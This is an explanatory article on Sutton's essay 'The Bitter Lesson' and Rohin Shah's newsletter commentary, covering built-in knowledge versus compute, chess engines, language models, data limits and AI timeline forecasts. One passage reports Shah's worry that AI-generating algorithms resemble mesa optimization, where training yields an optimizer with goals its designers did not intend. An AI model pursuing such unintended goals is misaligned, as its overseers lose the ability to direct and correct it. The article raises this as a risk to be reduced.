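# Rohin Shah on Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

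## What did Sutton argue, and what did Shah say about it?

*The Bitter Lesson* is a short essay on the history of artificial intelligence that Richard Sutton posted on his website on 13 March 2019. Sutton is a computer scientist and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial, error and reward. He argued that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task, and that AI researchers keep failing to learn this. A week later Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, commented on the essay in the *Alignment Newsletter*, his weekly digest of research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Shah accepted the lesson and defended it against one critic, but he said it applies only to a certain kind of goal and complained that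 Sutton had ignored data.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument starts from the assumption that the cost per unit of compute, the computation that goes into training or running an AI system, keeps falling exponentially. He calls this a generalization of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sutton gives no rate, but suppose the compute a dollar buys also doubles every two years. Over a three-year research project, the amount a fixed budget buys would grow to a little under three times as much, which a researcher can more or less ignore. Over twenty years, it would grow to about a thousand times as much.

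Sutton argues that most researchers have worked as though the available compute were fixed. Under that assumption, one of the few ways to improve a program is to give it embedded knowledge, which is human understanding of the task that designers build in instead of letting the system learn it. Sutton grants that this always helps in the short term. He adds that researchers enjoy it because the program then seems to work the way they believe their own minds work.

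Then the gains level off, and Sutton thinks the embedded knowledge can even hold back further progress. It tends to complicate a method so that the method can no longer make good use of extra compute. For example, a chess program might have a built-in ban on bringing the queen out early. The ban saves a slow machine a lot of work, but it stops a much faster machine from searching for exceptions that it could otherwise find. Time people spend encoding knowledge is also time they don't spend on general methods. Sutton writes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to.

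Sutton argues that search and learning overtake the hand-built systems. Search means trying many possibilities and keeping the good ones, and learning means improving from data or experience. He singles them out because they seem to keep improving without limit as compute grows. The lesson is bitter because the winning method is usually one that experts in the field had disliked.

Sutton supports the pattern with four cases:

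- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to exploit human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about twenty years later, after enormous efforts to avoid search by means of human knowledge of the game. Here learning mattered as well: programs played against themselves and learned to judge how good a position was.
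- **Speech recognition.** In a competition that DARPA, the US defense research agency, sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and of the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the product of a chain of unseen states with certain probabilities, and deep learning has since gone further in the same direction.
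- **Computer vision.** Early researchers had programs look for edges, for simple solid shapes or for hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks dispense with all that and keep only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and a few related assumptions.

Sutton chose these cases himself, after the fact. All four are tasks with a clear score. He does not count the fields in which methods with built-in knowledge have kept their lead, and he offers no measurements of how performance rose with compute. The mechanism is the stronger part of his argument. If compute keeps getting cheaper, and if one kind of method can make use of it while another cannot, the first will eventually perform better. Either condition could fail in a particular field, and people have mostly disputed the second.

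Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to write down how people think about space, objects or other agents. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that let a system discover these things. This goes further than his claim about compute, because a designer could agree that methods must scale and still want to build in a few facts about space.

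### The newsletter and the note

Shah had started the newsletter in 2018. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, he wrote most of it, and it had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022. He was a PhD student from 2014 to 2020. He joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah* page.

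Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, later introduced Shah as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind in an interview recorded on 4 December 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Shah was still publishing with the company the following autumn. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started, carries a piece by him and Anca Dragan on keeping the reasoning of AI systems readable. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported the launch on 16 September 2026. Shah's note on Sutton was a graduate student's quick reaction to a week-old blog post, but he now has a large say in how a leading lab approaches safety.

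Issue #49 went up on the forum LessWrong on 20 March 2019 (UTC), when the argument over the essay was already well under way. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) published a reply, *A Better Lesson*, dated 19 March. Shah opens by warning readers that the essay is controversial. He also says that his text combines summary and opinion, and is "more biased than my summaries usually are". Elsewhere in the issue he usually summarizes a paper first and labels his own view separately, but here readers have to compare his text with the essay to tell which thoughts are Sutton's.

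Shah treated Sutton's essay as news about AI research in general. He put it near the end, under "Other progress in AI", in a subsection for miscellaneous items. His main alignment material came first, including work on interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a neural network) and on how to stop AI systems from causing unwanted side effects.

The first of Shah's four paragraphs restates the lesson, mostly faithfully, with the same four cases. He keeps the claim about compute but drops Sutton's second conclusion, that researchers should build in only meta-methods. This omission allows for his second paragraph, a reply to the machine-learning researcher Shimon Whiteson, who had pointed out how much human design there is in the systems Sutton celebrates. Shah sees no conflict, because he takes the lesson to be a rule about which knowledge to build in: researchers should aim for algorithms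 that can use large amounts of compute, and embed human knowledge only in ways that preserve this (Shah's criterion). In the third paragraph, he says who the lesson is for. He openly disagrees with Sutton only in the fourth, where he says Sutton fails to acknowledge the importance of data, which can hold back progress even when compute is plentiful.

### Building for the long run and building for now

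Third, Shah observes that the lesson comes from the perspective of someone who wants AI systems with the most general capabilities possible. If the goal is instead "something that works reliably now", he says it is a good idea to embed human knowledge of the domain, because it does improve performance. But he warns that the builder should expect a better system, with less embedded knowledge, to replace this one in time.

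Shah gives no example, but Sutton's speech recognition case can supply one. A company in the early 1970s might have a year to deliver a machine that recognizes spoken commands in a warehouse. Compute will hardly change in that year, and it would be silly for the company to wait twenty years for it to become cheap. But the engineers can make the program waste less of it. They can give the program a list of the forty words the workers will use, specify the phonemes in each word, and rule out sequences of sound that a human mouth does not produce. Each addition leaves a slow computer with fewer possibilities to check, which makes the machine more accurate straight away.

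It would also be a mistake for the company to expect its rules to last, because a list of forty words does not get better on a faster computer. This is why Shah speaks of replacement rather than improvement. In speech recognition, the replacement happened twice. Hidden Markov models replaced systems that relied on knowledge of phonemes and vocal tracts, and then deep learning, which relies "even less on human knowledge" in Sutton's words, replaced hidden Markov models. So "less embedded knowledge" compares one generation of systems with the next, and does not require any of them to start with no knowledge at all.

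Sutton's account complicates the example, because he says the statistical methods won the DARPA competition itself. If so, hand-built knowledge may already have been the wrong choice for a general speech recognizer, and the right one only for a narrow job like the warehouse. Shah's advice depends on how long "now" lasts, and he gives no estimate. Sutton comes closer to one when he says that massively more compute arrives over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". That is long enough for a company with a one-year contract, but a company that needs fifteen years of service to recover its costs might do better to start with the general method and accept worse results at first.

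Shah's distinction departs from Sutton's argument less than it might seem. Sutton already concedes that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. But he also calls the effort that went into such systems "a colossal waste", which sounds like a criticism of everyone who built them. Under Shah's distinction, that criticism applies only to people who were trying to make progress toward general AI. An engineer with a deadline had a different goal and may have achieved it. Sutton's ending fits this reading, since he says there that he wants agents that can make discoveries as people do.

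Sutton worries that the short-term payoff comes quickly and feels like progress, so researchers stay with the approach long after they should have left it. Shah considers the same payoff a good reason to build the system, provided that the builder knows what to expect. That works when research and shipping a product are different people's goals. But some research groups also have to ship a product, and Shah's paragraph doesn't cover when they should stop adding rules.

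### AI timelines, prosaic alignment and the scaling hypothesis

Shah's note mentions neither prosaic alignment nor AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level, such as doing most human intellectual work. He does predict that systems with less embedded knowledge will replace those with more, but he says only that this will happen "in time." The same issue has a forecasting section with an item about a new set of questions on the prediction site Metaculus. That item gives AGI timelines as an example of what people might want to forecast, but Shah doesn't connect it to Sutton's essay.

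Prosaic alignment is work on making advanced AI do what people intend, assuming that someone will build it by extending known machine-learning methods. People also use the phrase more loosely for the techniques themselves, as Wiblin did in the 2025 interview when he asked Shah about "prosaic, ordinary alignment techniques", meaning the sort of thing that AI companies already do. The bitter lesson bears on the assumption that known methods will lead to advanced AI, since it is a claim about which methods work best. In 2019 Shah did not work out what it implied for that assumption.

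Sutton's bitter lesson is a weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis, which often accompanies it. The bitter lesson is that general methods that scale with compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. It leaves open whether anybody has yet invented the method that will lead to general intelligence. The scaling hypothesis, which Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) discussed by name in a later issue, #156, is that training ever larger neural networks of a known kind on more varied data is enough to reach general intelligence.

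## Does the human design in successful AI refute the lesson?

Shimon Whiteson, the Oxford researcher whom Shah answers in his second paragraph, thought Sutton had the history backwards. In a Twitter thread quoted in Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning* (2019), Whiteson pointed out that the winning systems are full of human ideas. Image classifiers use convolution, and other networks use recurrence, which means reading a sequence one step at a time and carrying a memory forward. Shah's summary of Whiteson adds two ideas behind AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi. These are self-play and a form of tree search, which looks ahead through moves and replies. Faster computers get more out of these methods, but people had to invent them.

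Whiteson also answers the failures on Sutton's list by saying that AI researchers followed an ordinary research strategy: "try many things and discard the 99% that fail". If nearly all ideas fail, a long list of failed attempts to build in knowledge is weak evidence against doing so. He considers the 1% that survived as crucial to modern AI as the massive computing resources.

Brooks argues for a similar view in six points. He begins with convolution too. Humans designed it because an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and he thinks that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Second, people see a red sign as red in almost any light, but designers had not built this ability into the image networks of 2019. Brooks blames this for a well-known failure, in which a network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with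 pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Engineers could collect and label enough images to teach a network about color, but he calls that "sleight of hand", because the people who prepare the images are still supplying the knowledge. His third point is that for most problems someone also has to design a suitable network and training procedure.

The other three points are mostly about resources. A network may need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and only very large companies can pay for the training. Moore's law is slowing, and Brooks cites computer architects who think the doubling time for a single chip is growing from one year to twenty. Power is also a limit, since the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts and a human brain uses about 20. Chip designers are responding with special-purpose chips, which require more human ingenuity and tie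 the hardware to one kind of network. Brooks concludes that people should compare the total resources each solution requires, including human effort.

A slowdown that severe would badly weaken Sutton's argument. If compute per dollar doubled only every twenty years, a fixed budget would buy twice as much after two decades, not a thousand times as much. Michael Nielsen, a self-described non-expert who wrote notes on Sutton's essay, also expects Moore's law to fade. But he guesses that dedicated hardware, three-dimensional chips and better manufacturing could still make compute a million times cheaper over the next few decades. Brooks's points about design don't depend on how much cheaper compute gets. Like Whiteson, he says that human knowledge went into the systems that won.

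### Shah's criterion

Shah, who doesn't mention Brooks, accepts Whiteson's examples but denies that they count against Sutton. His criterion in the Alignment Newsletter lets researchers "be clever and embed important knowledge" unless that knowledge keeps a system from improving as compute grows. He thinks people could have used this criterion to see in advance that much past and current AI research was misguided, and that it would not have ruled out any of the major advances. He names one such advance, the convolutional network.

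Hand-made image features are a good example of design that fails the criterion. One well-known kind, HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), records the directions in which brightness changes across an image. A typical version reduces each 8-by-8-pixel square to nine counts, one for each range of directions. A learning algorithm then uses the counts to decide, for example, whether the picture contains a pedestrian. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) treats HOG as the middle stage of a pattern that repeats across machine learning. People first try to program the whole system, then hand-code some parts and let the machine learn how to use them, and finally let it learn everything. Computer vision reached the final stage in about 2012. A faster computer can run a bigger learning algorithm on the nine counts, but HOG got stuck at the middle stage because more computing power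 can't recover what the counts leave out, such as color.

A convolutional network has human knowledge in it too. Its designers have assumed that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A filter five pixels square, for example, has 25 weights. The network multiplies each of the 25 pixels under the filter by its weight and adds up the results, then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats this with the same weights. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 such positions. If each position had its own weight for every pixel in the image, the layer would need about 2.5 billion weights instead of 25.

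But the engineers haven't said which patterns to look for. A filter's 25 weights start as random numbers and change during training, so one filter may come to respond to edges and another to patches of color. With more compute, engineers can add filters and layers and train on more images, and the assumption about position remains useful. A commenter on Brooks's post described the trick as encoding knowledge so that it constrains incorrect solutions but not correct ones, and added that it is "not at all obvious how to do that".

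Built-in knowledge may stay useful even longer in physics. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which simulates quantum fields on a grid. Cranmer says that some of its problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. He suspects that learning without them takes exponentially more data and compute. If the compute needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, each doubling of compute would let a network without the symmetries handle only a slightly larger problem, so cheaper compute would be a poor substitute for building them in.

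### Can anyone apply it in advance?

Shah made his claim about foresight in 2019, when he already knew which methods had won, and a winning method is easy to call scalable after the fact. But the judgment about image features doesn't need hindsight. A researcher in 2006 could have seen that HOG discards color and that no amount of compute can recover it.

The same researcher could not have used the criterion to predict that convolutional networks would win. Many methods can use more compute and still fail, and many of Whiteson's failed 99% may have been like that. Shah says only that the criterion would not have ruled out the major advances. It can therefore help researchers reject some lines of research, but it doesn't help them much in choosing among the rest.

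A stricter way to apply the lesson would be to measure how fast each method improves. Suppose a vision program with hand-made features labels 70% of images correctly and gains one percentage point each time its compute doubles. A program that learns its own features starts at 50% and gains three points per doubling. The second program catches up after ten doublings, which takes twenty years if compute doubles every two years. Researchers who compared only today's scores, and not the rates of improvement, would back the wrong program.

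The rates may change, and nobody can yet afford to test the range where they matter most. Clune grants that hand-made features gave better vision systems before 2012. Nielsen has a related complaint about Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. "Ultimately" could mean in five years or in a hundred, so the claim doesn't help a researcher decide what to do in the meantime. He guesses that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997, would have trounced AlphaZero's approach if someone had tried it that year.

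Nielsen also points out that Deep Blue was a hybrid. It evaluated about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file that its own pawn blocked, if that pawn might soon capture an enemy pawn. According to Deep Blue's developers, this mattered a great deal in the second game of the 1997 match. Sutton rightly counts the match as a victory for search, but anyone applying the criterion also has to explain the role of those features.

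### Stockfish

Stockfish, the best chess program today, is still a hybrid of alpha-beta search and a neural network. The search looks ahead, skipping lines of play once it finds that a sensible opponent would avoid them, and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020, this function combined chess concepts that experts had written by hand. In August of that year, the developers added a neural network that had learned from evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* put the new version's advantage at more than 80 Elo rating points, enough to score about 61% against the old one. The gap later grew to about 250 points, according to the project's wiki, as quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*. The developers then removed the hand-written evaluation and announced a fully neural approach in the release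 notes for Stockfish 16.1.

Unlike the developments described so far, the development of search in chess programs went against what Sutton would expect. According to *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010), Deep Blue was "probably the last brute-force searcher", and the top programs that followed it skip much of the search using rules that programmers tuned over years. With null-move pruning, for example, the program checks what would happen if it gave up its turn. If its position would still be very good, it doesn't search that line any deeper. This relies on the fact that having the move in chess is almost always an advantage.

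Such rules make Stockfish much stronger. Joost VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, estimated that pruning at shallow depth was worth about 200 Elo. Futility pruning, which drops lines whose score is already so lopsided that searching further seems pointless, was worth about 50.

These rules could easily have failed Shah's criterion, as a flat ban on early queen moves would, but the developers have taken care that they don't. In the 2025 search code of Stockfish, the margin for futility pruning grows with the depth that remains to search, so the program prunes less where it can search further. According to a comment at the top of the code, the effect of certain values changes with thinking time, and anyone who alters them must test the change in games where each side has at least three minutes, plus a little extra per move. VandeVondele's estimates came from games with ten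 seconds a side. Stockfish's developers therefore already apply something like Shah's criterion when they test changes before accepting them.

The hand-written evaluation is a more awkward case, because it never prevented Stockfish from using more compute for search. In the tests of August 2020, the network led by 93 Elo when each side had one processor thread and ten seconds a game, and by 89 Elo when each had eight threads and twenty seconds. The old evaluation fell no further behind with roughly sixteen times the computation. Two tests are limited evidence, but they suggest that its weakness was in learning. Developers could tune the concepts they had chosen, but training on millions more positions would not have added new ones.

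So the criterion gives the right answer here only if people apply it to each part of a program and ask about compute for learning as well as for search. Someone who asked in 2019 whether Stockfish as a whole got better on a faster machine would have said yes and left the old evaluation in place. If people apply the criterion that loosely, almost any winner does count as scalable.

Since then, people have put chess knowledge back in at a different point, the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 gives the network direct information about which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, dated 5 September 2026 (VandeVondele 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*), adds features for pairs of pawns. Each version gained up to about 45 Elo over the one before, but that gain comes from all its changes combined.

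Leela Chess Zero, a rival that learned through self-play, contains less human chess knowledge than Stockfish. Stockfish beat it 57.5 to 42.5 in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (Chessdom, *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*). In 2026, Stockfish won its twelfth season title in a row (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

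This is good evidence that human design can remain useful through decades of cheaper compute, but it doesn't clearly show that the purer method is worse. Leela runs on graphics chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so the match does not compare them on equal hardware. Stockfish, the program with more human design, also wins partly by learning from Leela. Its developers train its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network has scored, and they call Leela's data "essential" in the notes for Stockfish 17.

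### Will machines take over the design?

Shah's criterion leaves researchers with plenty to do, since somebody has to invent techniques like convolution. Clune argues that machines will eventually do this too. He says most of the field follows a "manual" path, in which researchers invent building blocks one at a time, on the unspoken assumption that somebody will later combine dozens or hundreds of them into a general intelligence. He instead proposes AI-generating algorithms, which would learn the network's structure, the learning algorithm, and the training environments. He lists convolution among the building blocks that such an algorithm might find on its own.

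Clune cites Sutton in support, along with the shift from hand-made to learned features. He adds that automatic searches had already found network designs that beat the best human ones on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. He also points to evolution, a very simple algorithm that produced the human mind.

But evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and so would Clune's approach. A search that tries a thousand network designs and trains each one in full takes a thousand times as much compute as training a single network. If the compute available for a given price doubles every two years, it would take about twenty years before the search could be run on today's budget for training one network. There are shortcuts, and Clune expects more. Still, he thinks the manual path will probably produce better systems in the near to middle term, and he is very unsure which path will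 reach general AI first. He also acknowledges that people may have to supply some "materials", such as the types of artificial neuron.

Shah discussed the proposal later in 2019, in issue #63 of the Alignment Newsletter. In the summary, he and Yuxi Liu present Clune's plan as an extension of the bitter lesson. In his opinion below the summary, Shah calls the plan a natural one to pursue for AGI, especially given the growth of compute, and doesn't defend human design against it.

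Shah has two other worries. First, the plan closely resembles mesa optimization, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimizer, possibly with goals its designers did not intend. Here the designers would be trying to produce an optimizer, and Shah regrets that Clune offers no ideas for reducing the risks. Second, most of the training environments would have to be simulations. Shah suspects that the complexity of the real world was crucial to the evolution of intelligence, and that this complexity will be hard to simulate. He says Neural MMO, a simulated game world for many agents, is nowhere near complex enough.

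None of this contradicts Shah's note on Sutton. He wrote that designers may embed knowledge that scales, but he didn't claim they will always need to. He expected systems with less embedded knowledge to replace those with more. If Clune is right, researchers can still use that criterion to decide what they can safely build in today, but fewer things will meet it over time. Shah's worry about simulations suggests that the design of the simulated world might meet it for a long time, because somebody has to set up a world rich enough to learn from.

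### Are language models a case of the lesson?

Large language models learn mainly by predicting text that people have written, so they take in human knowledge without anyone programming it in. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview of 26 September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people use his essay to justify scaling up these models. Sutton was not sure that they should. He said that language models clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more example of methods that rely on human knowledge eventually being surpassed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from experience.

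Patel asked why one couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton granted that nothing in principle makes this a bad idea, but said in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that people get locked into relying on human knowledge. AlphaZero supports his claim, since it improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by doing without human games. But "always" is too strong, because Stockfish's developers started with a program full of human knowledge, added a learned evaluation, and still have the strongest engine.

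Sutton's doubt also depends on whose knowledge counts. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) points out that his essay is about researchers building their own understanding of a task into a system, which leaves a loophole for knowledge that comes in through the training data. Language models are a triumph for the lesson if only the researchers' knowledge counts, because nobody wrote the rules of grammar into them. The post argues that the knowledge in the data should count too, which makes language models more dependent on people than any earlier system. It calls chess and Go misleading examples because a game program can generate unlimited data by playing, while somebody has to write a text before a language model can learn from it. This is close to Brooks's point about labeled images.

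Sutton's remarks fit Shah's reading better than they fit a general ban on human knowledge. He complained that language models scale with compute only "up to the limits of the Internet", where human text runs out, and said that learning from experience would be more scalable. In the same interview, he counted the success of language models as a win for simple, general methods, which he could hardly have done if he thought any use of human knowledge was a mistake.

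Sutton even came close to Whiteson's view when Patel asked him about networks that cope well with new situations. He said the credit belongs to researchers, who try different things until they find one that works. He also called the lesson an observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy. By Shah's criterion, the human knowledge in language models is no objection to them as long as more compute keeps making them better. Whether it will depends on what happens when they have used up the text people have written.

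## What does Shah's objection about data mean for AI timelines?

The bitter lesson seems to offer a way to forecast AI progress. If compute determines how good AI systems get, a forecaster can estimate how much compute an advanced system would need, then use the growth in available compute to project when there will be enough. For example, if the system needs a million times as much compute as today's largest training run, and the largest run grows tenfold every two years, somebody could train it twelve years from now.

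Shah objects that Sutton leaves out data. If data is the bottleneck, the system will arrive later than the compute needed to build it, and the forecast will fail. Shah didn't draw this inference about timelines himself.

### Why the history of AI may mislead

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah says that the advances of the time came where data had been "around for a long time" or where a simulation could produce it. They happened once somebody put in enough engineering effort and compute to train a big enough model on that data. Compute was growing much faster than data, so the breakthroughs came in fields where compute had been the bottleneck. Shah adds that this "doesn't mean data bottlenecks don't exist".

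Shah is describing a selection effect. Suppose ten problems are waiting for compute and ten for data, and over five years compute grows a thousandfold while data grows by 50%. The first ten problems see breakthroughs and the other ten make little progress. Someone who writes a history of the breakthroughs will find more compute behind each one, and may conclude that compute is all that matters. The problems that would correct this impression are missing from the history because they had no breakthroughs.

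Sutton's four cases fit this description well. The game programs could generate their own data, and for speech and vision, people had already collected recordings and labeled pictures. For example, researchers published the ImageNet collection in 2009, three years before a neural network won the contest that used it.

As an example of the other kind of problem, suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients with a rare disease will respond to a drug. It has 400 patient records and can collect more only as fast as people fall ill. With a thousand times as much compute, it could train a much larger network on those records, but the network would mostly memorize them.

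Shah's objection means that Sutton's four successes are poor evidence about how often compute will be the bottleneck in other fields. It doesn't undermine Sutton's mechanism in the fields where that mechanism has worked.

A data bottleneck can also ease if algorithms come to need less data. According to an item on forecasting in the same issue of the newsletter, sample efficiency on Atari games had doubled roughly every year, meaning that each year programs needed half as much play to reach the same skill. Ten years at that rate would cut the data requirement to about a thousandth. But an Atari game is a simulation that researchers can run as often as they like while they improve the algorithm, so the hospital can't count on the same rate.

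### Welling on scarce data

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also stressed data in his reply to Sutton that spring, *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* According to the newsletter issue *Marvel, Stanford & CMU NLP Playlists, Voynich, Bitter Lesson Vol. 2*, his argument is based on the bias-variance trade-off. A learning method needs little inductive bias, or built-in assumptions, when it has plenty of data, but those assumptions help when data is sparse.

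The hospital's doctors might assume that the response to the drug rises in a straight line with the dose. A model with this assumption has only two numbers to estimate, so it would give similar answers if the hospital had treated a different 400 patients. A large network can fit almost any pattern, including chance patterns in these 400 patients, so its predictions would change a lot with a different group. With four million records, the chance patterns would average out, and the straight line would be the bigger problem because the real response may level off at high doses.

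Sutton and Shah both expect systems with less built-in knowledge to win eventually, as compute grows. But Welling's argument implies that if the hospital still has only hundreds of records, building in the doctors' assumption could remain the better choice for decades, however cheap compute becomes. Shah's criterion wouldn't reveal this, since it only concerns whether built-in knowledge stops a system from using more compute.

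### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known forecast that starts from compute. People usually call her 2020 draft report "Bio Anchors", because she used biology to estimate how much compute advanced AI would need. Shah devoted issue #121 of the Alignment Newsletter to it.

Cotra wanted to know when somebody would be able and willing to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her key assumption was that a neural network would probably be transformative if it used about as much computation as a human brain. Her median estimate for the brain was 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. She multiplied this by ten to allow for the algorithms of 2020, and calculated that such a network would have about 300 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.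 Using earlier studies of how data needs grow with network size, she estimated that it would need to train on about 10 trillion data points.

To estimate how much compute would be available, Cotra assumed that the amount a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double about every two years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Her median estimate for the year when enough compute would be available was 2052. She guessed that the reasons to expect an earlier or later date roughly canceled out, and rounded to 2050.

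This model includes data only as a reason to need more compute. Cotra assumed that the cost of obtaining data would be negligible compared with the cost of compute, and argued for this in the report. How much the assumption matters depends on what she called the horizon, the length of time an AI has to act before it gets one piece of meaningful feedback. For predicting text, the horizon might be a second, so 10 trillion data points would come to about 300,000 years of experience. People have already written that much text.

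For a task with a horizon of a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, the total is about 300 billion years of experience. Everyone on Earth would have to supply examples day and night for forty years. Nobody is going to collect that much, so an AI would have to produce the experience itself, as AlphaZero did. Somebody would first have to build a simulated world in which practice resembled the real task and could be scored reliably. Cotra listed data, environments and human feedback among the things that could hold AI up even with enough compute, but she didn't expect them to.

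### How much text does more compute need?

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much more data to use when training language models with more compute. For each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes on as much text as the budget allowed and looked for the size that made the fewest errors. Their results suggest that with ten times the compute, one should train a model 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much data (Alignment Newsletter #173, 2022). An earlier study had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data.

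To test their finding, they built Chinchilla. It had a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and trained on four times as much text with the same total compute. It beat Gopher on a wide variety of measures.

People soon turned the result into a rule of thumb that the best use of a compute budget is to train on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. With 100 times that compute, the best model under this rule would have 700 billion parameters and train on 14 trillion tokens, ten times as many of each. In slides for a talk on the bitter lesson, Rogers (2026) asks why scaling requires more data at all if more compute is the solution.

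Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate is a little over 200 times what Chinchilla used. Under the rule, training on all of that text would take about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, puts the recent growth in training compute at 3.6-fold a year. A developer who started with Chinchilla's budget in 2022 and kept to that pace would run out of text in about 2030. Finding three times as much text would delay that by less than two years.

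Companies now train smaller models on much more text than the rule recommends, because they care about the cost of running a model for millions of users as well as its quality for a given training budget. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. It took only about a fifth more compute than Chinchilla but more than ten times as much text. Developers also stretch the supply of data by reusing good text, having models write some of the training material, and adding a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model practices on tasks.

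Shah thought Chinchilla's effect on timelines depended on the forecasting method. Someone who extrapolates from past progress should expect advanced AI sooner, because the same compute now produces a better model. Cotra's method fixes the model's size first, and a model of that size now needs more data and therefore more compute, so the forecast date moves later. Shah wasn't sure whether someone using this method should also assume a smaller model. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *link training compute optimal large language models* had a similar disagreement. One thought the result would delay Cotra's date by a few years, while another thought timelines should shorten overall.

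### What Shah has forecast

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* from August 2019, five months after the note on Sutton, Shah put the chance of AGI within two decades at about 50%, and stressed how uncertain he was. He gave a 30–40% chance that it would arrive in that time through essentially current techniques, such as deep learning with a lot of compute.

Shah imagined training a system on so many different tasks that few situations would be unfamiliar to it. This plan depends on having those tasks. The interviewer, Asya Bergal, pointed out that he was also assuming compute would grow enough. He conceded, "I don't have good reasons for believing that," and said he should perhaps lower his numbers.

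Shah also applied the question of embedded knowledge to human babies, asking how much evolution had built into them. He doubted that they know much at birth. He said a baby gets far more data than the AI systems of 2019 did, and can move around and test what happens when it touches things. If he learned that evolution had built in a lot of knowledge, he would expect AGI to take longer.

In 2020, Shah adopted the output of Cotra's model with a few changes and got a median of about 2055 for transformative AI. Some changes brought the date forward. For instance, he put more weight on short and medium horizons, because even a scientist who needs a working year to produce one data point has a horizon of only about 2,000 hours. Others pushed the date back. He thought Cotra's spending figures were closer to an upper limit than to a prediction, since a $1 billion training run in 2025 could mean a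 $10 billion project, or about 40% of Google's yearly research budget at the time.

Shah also worried more than Cotra about practical obstacles, such as getting the right data and environments in time, making AI systems aligned and reliable, and a possible public backlash. If this had been his only disagreement with her, he would have moved her estimate from 2050 to 2055 or 2060. He never said how much of that five-to-ten-year delay was due to data.

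In his most recent estimate, from the December 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Shah thought it would take "a decade maybe" to reach AI that is barely on par with human AI researchers. He thought progress would then speed up over years rather than months, because the first automated researchers might explore countless dead ends and cost more than people. He noted that others would once have called this timeline extremely short, but now call it medium to long.

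These numbers don't form a trend, because AGI, transformative AI and AI on par with AI researchers are different milestones, and Shah might expect them to arrive years apart.

### Has data held AI back?

Language models were a success of the kind Shah had described. People had been putting text online for decades before companies spent enough on compute to train large models on it.

DeepMind trained every model in the Gopher family on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had more compute but no more text. According to issue #173 of the Alignment Newsletter, the larger models did much better on questions about medicine, science and the humanities, but size made little difference or even hurt in mathematics, logic and common sense. Someone who saw those results might reasonably have predicted that mathematics would be one of the last subjects AI mastered.

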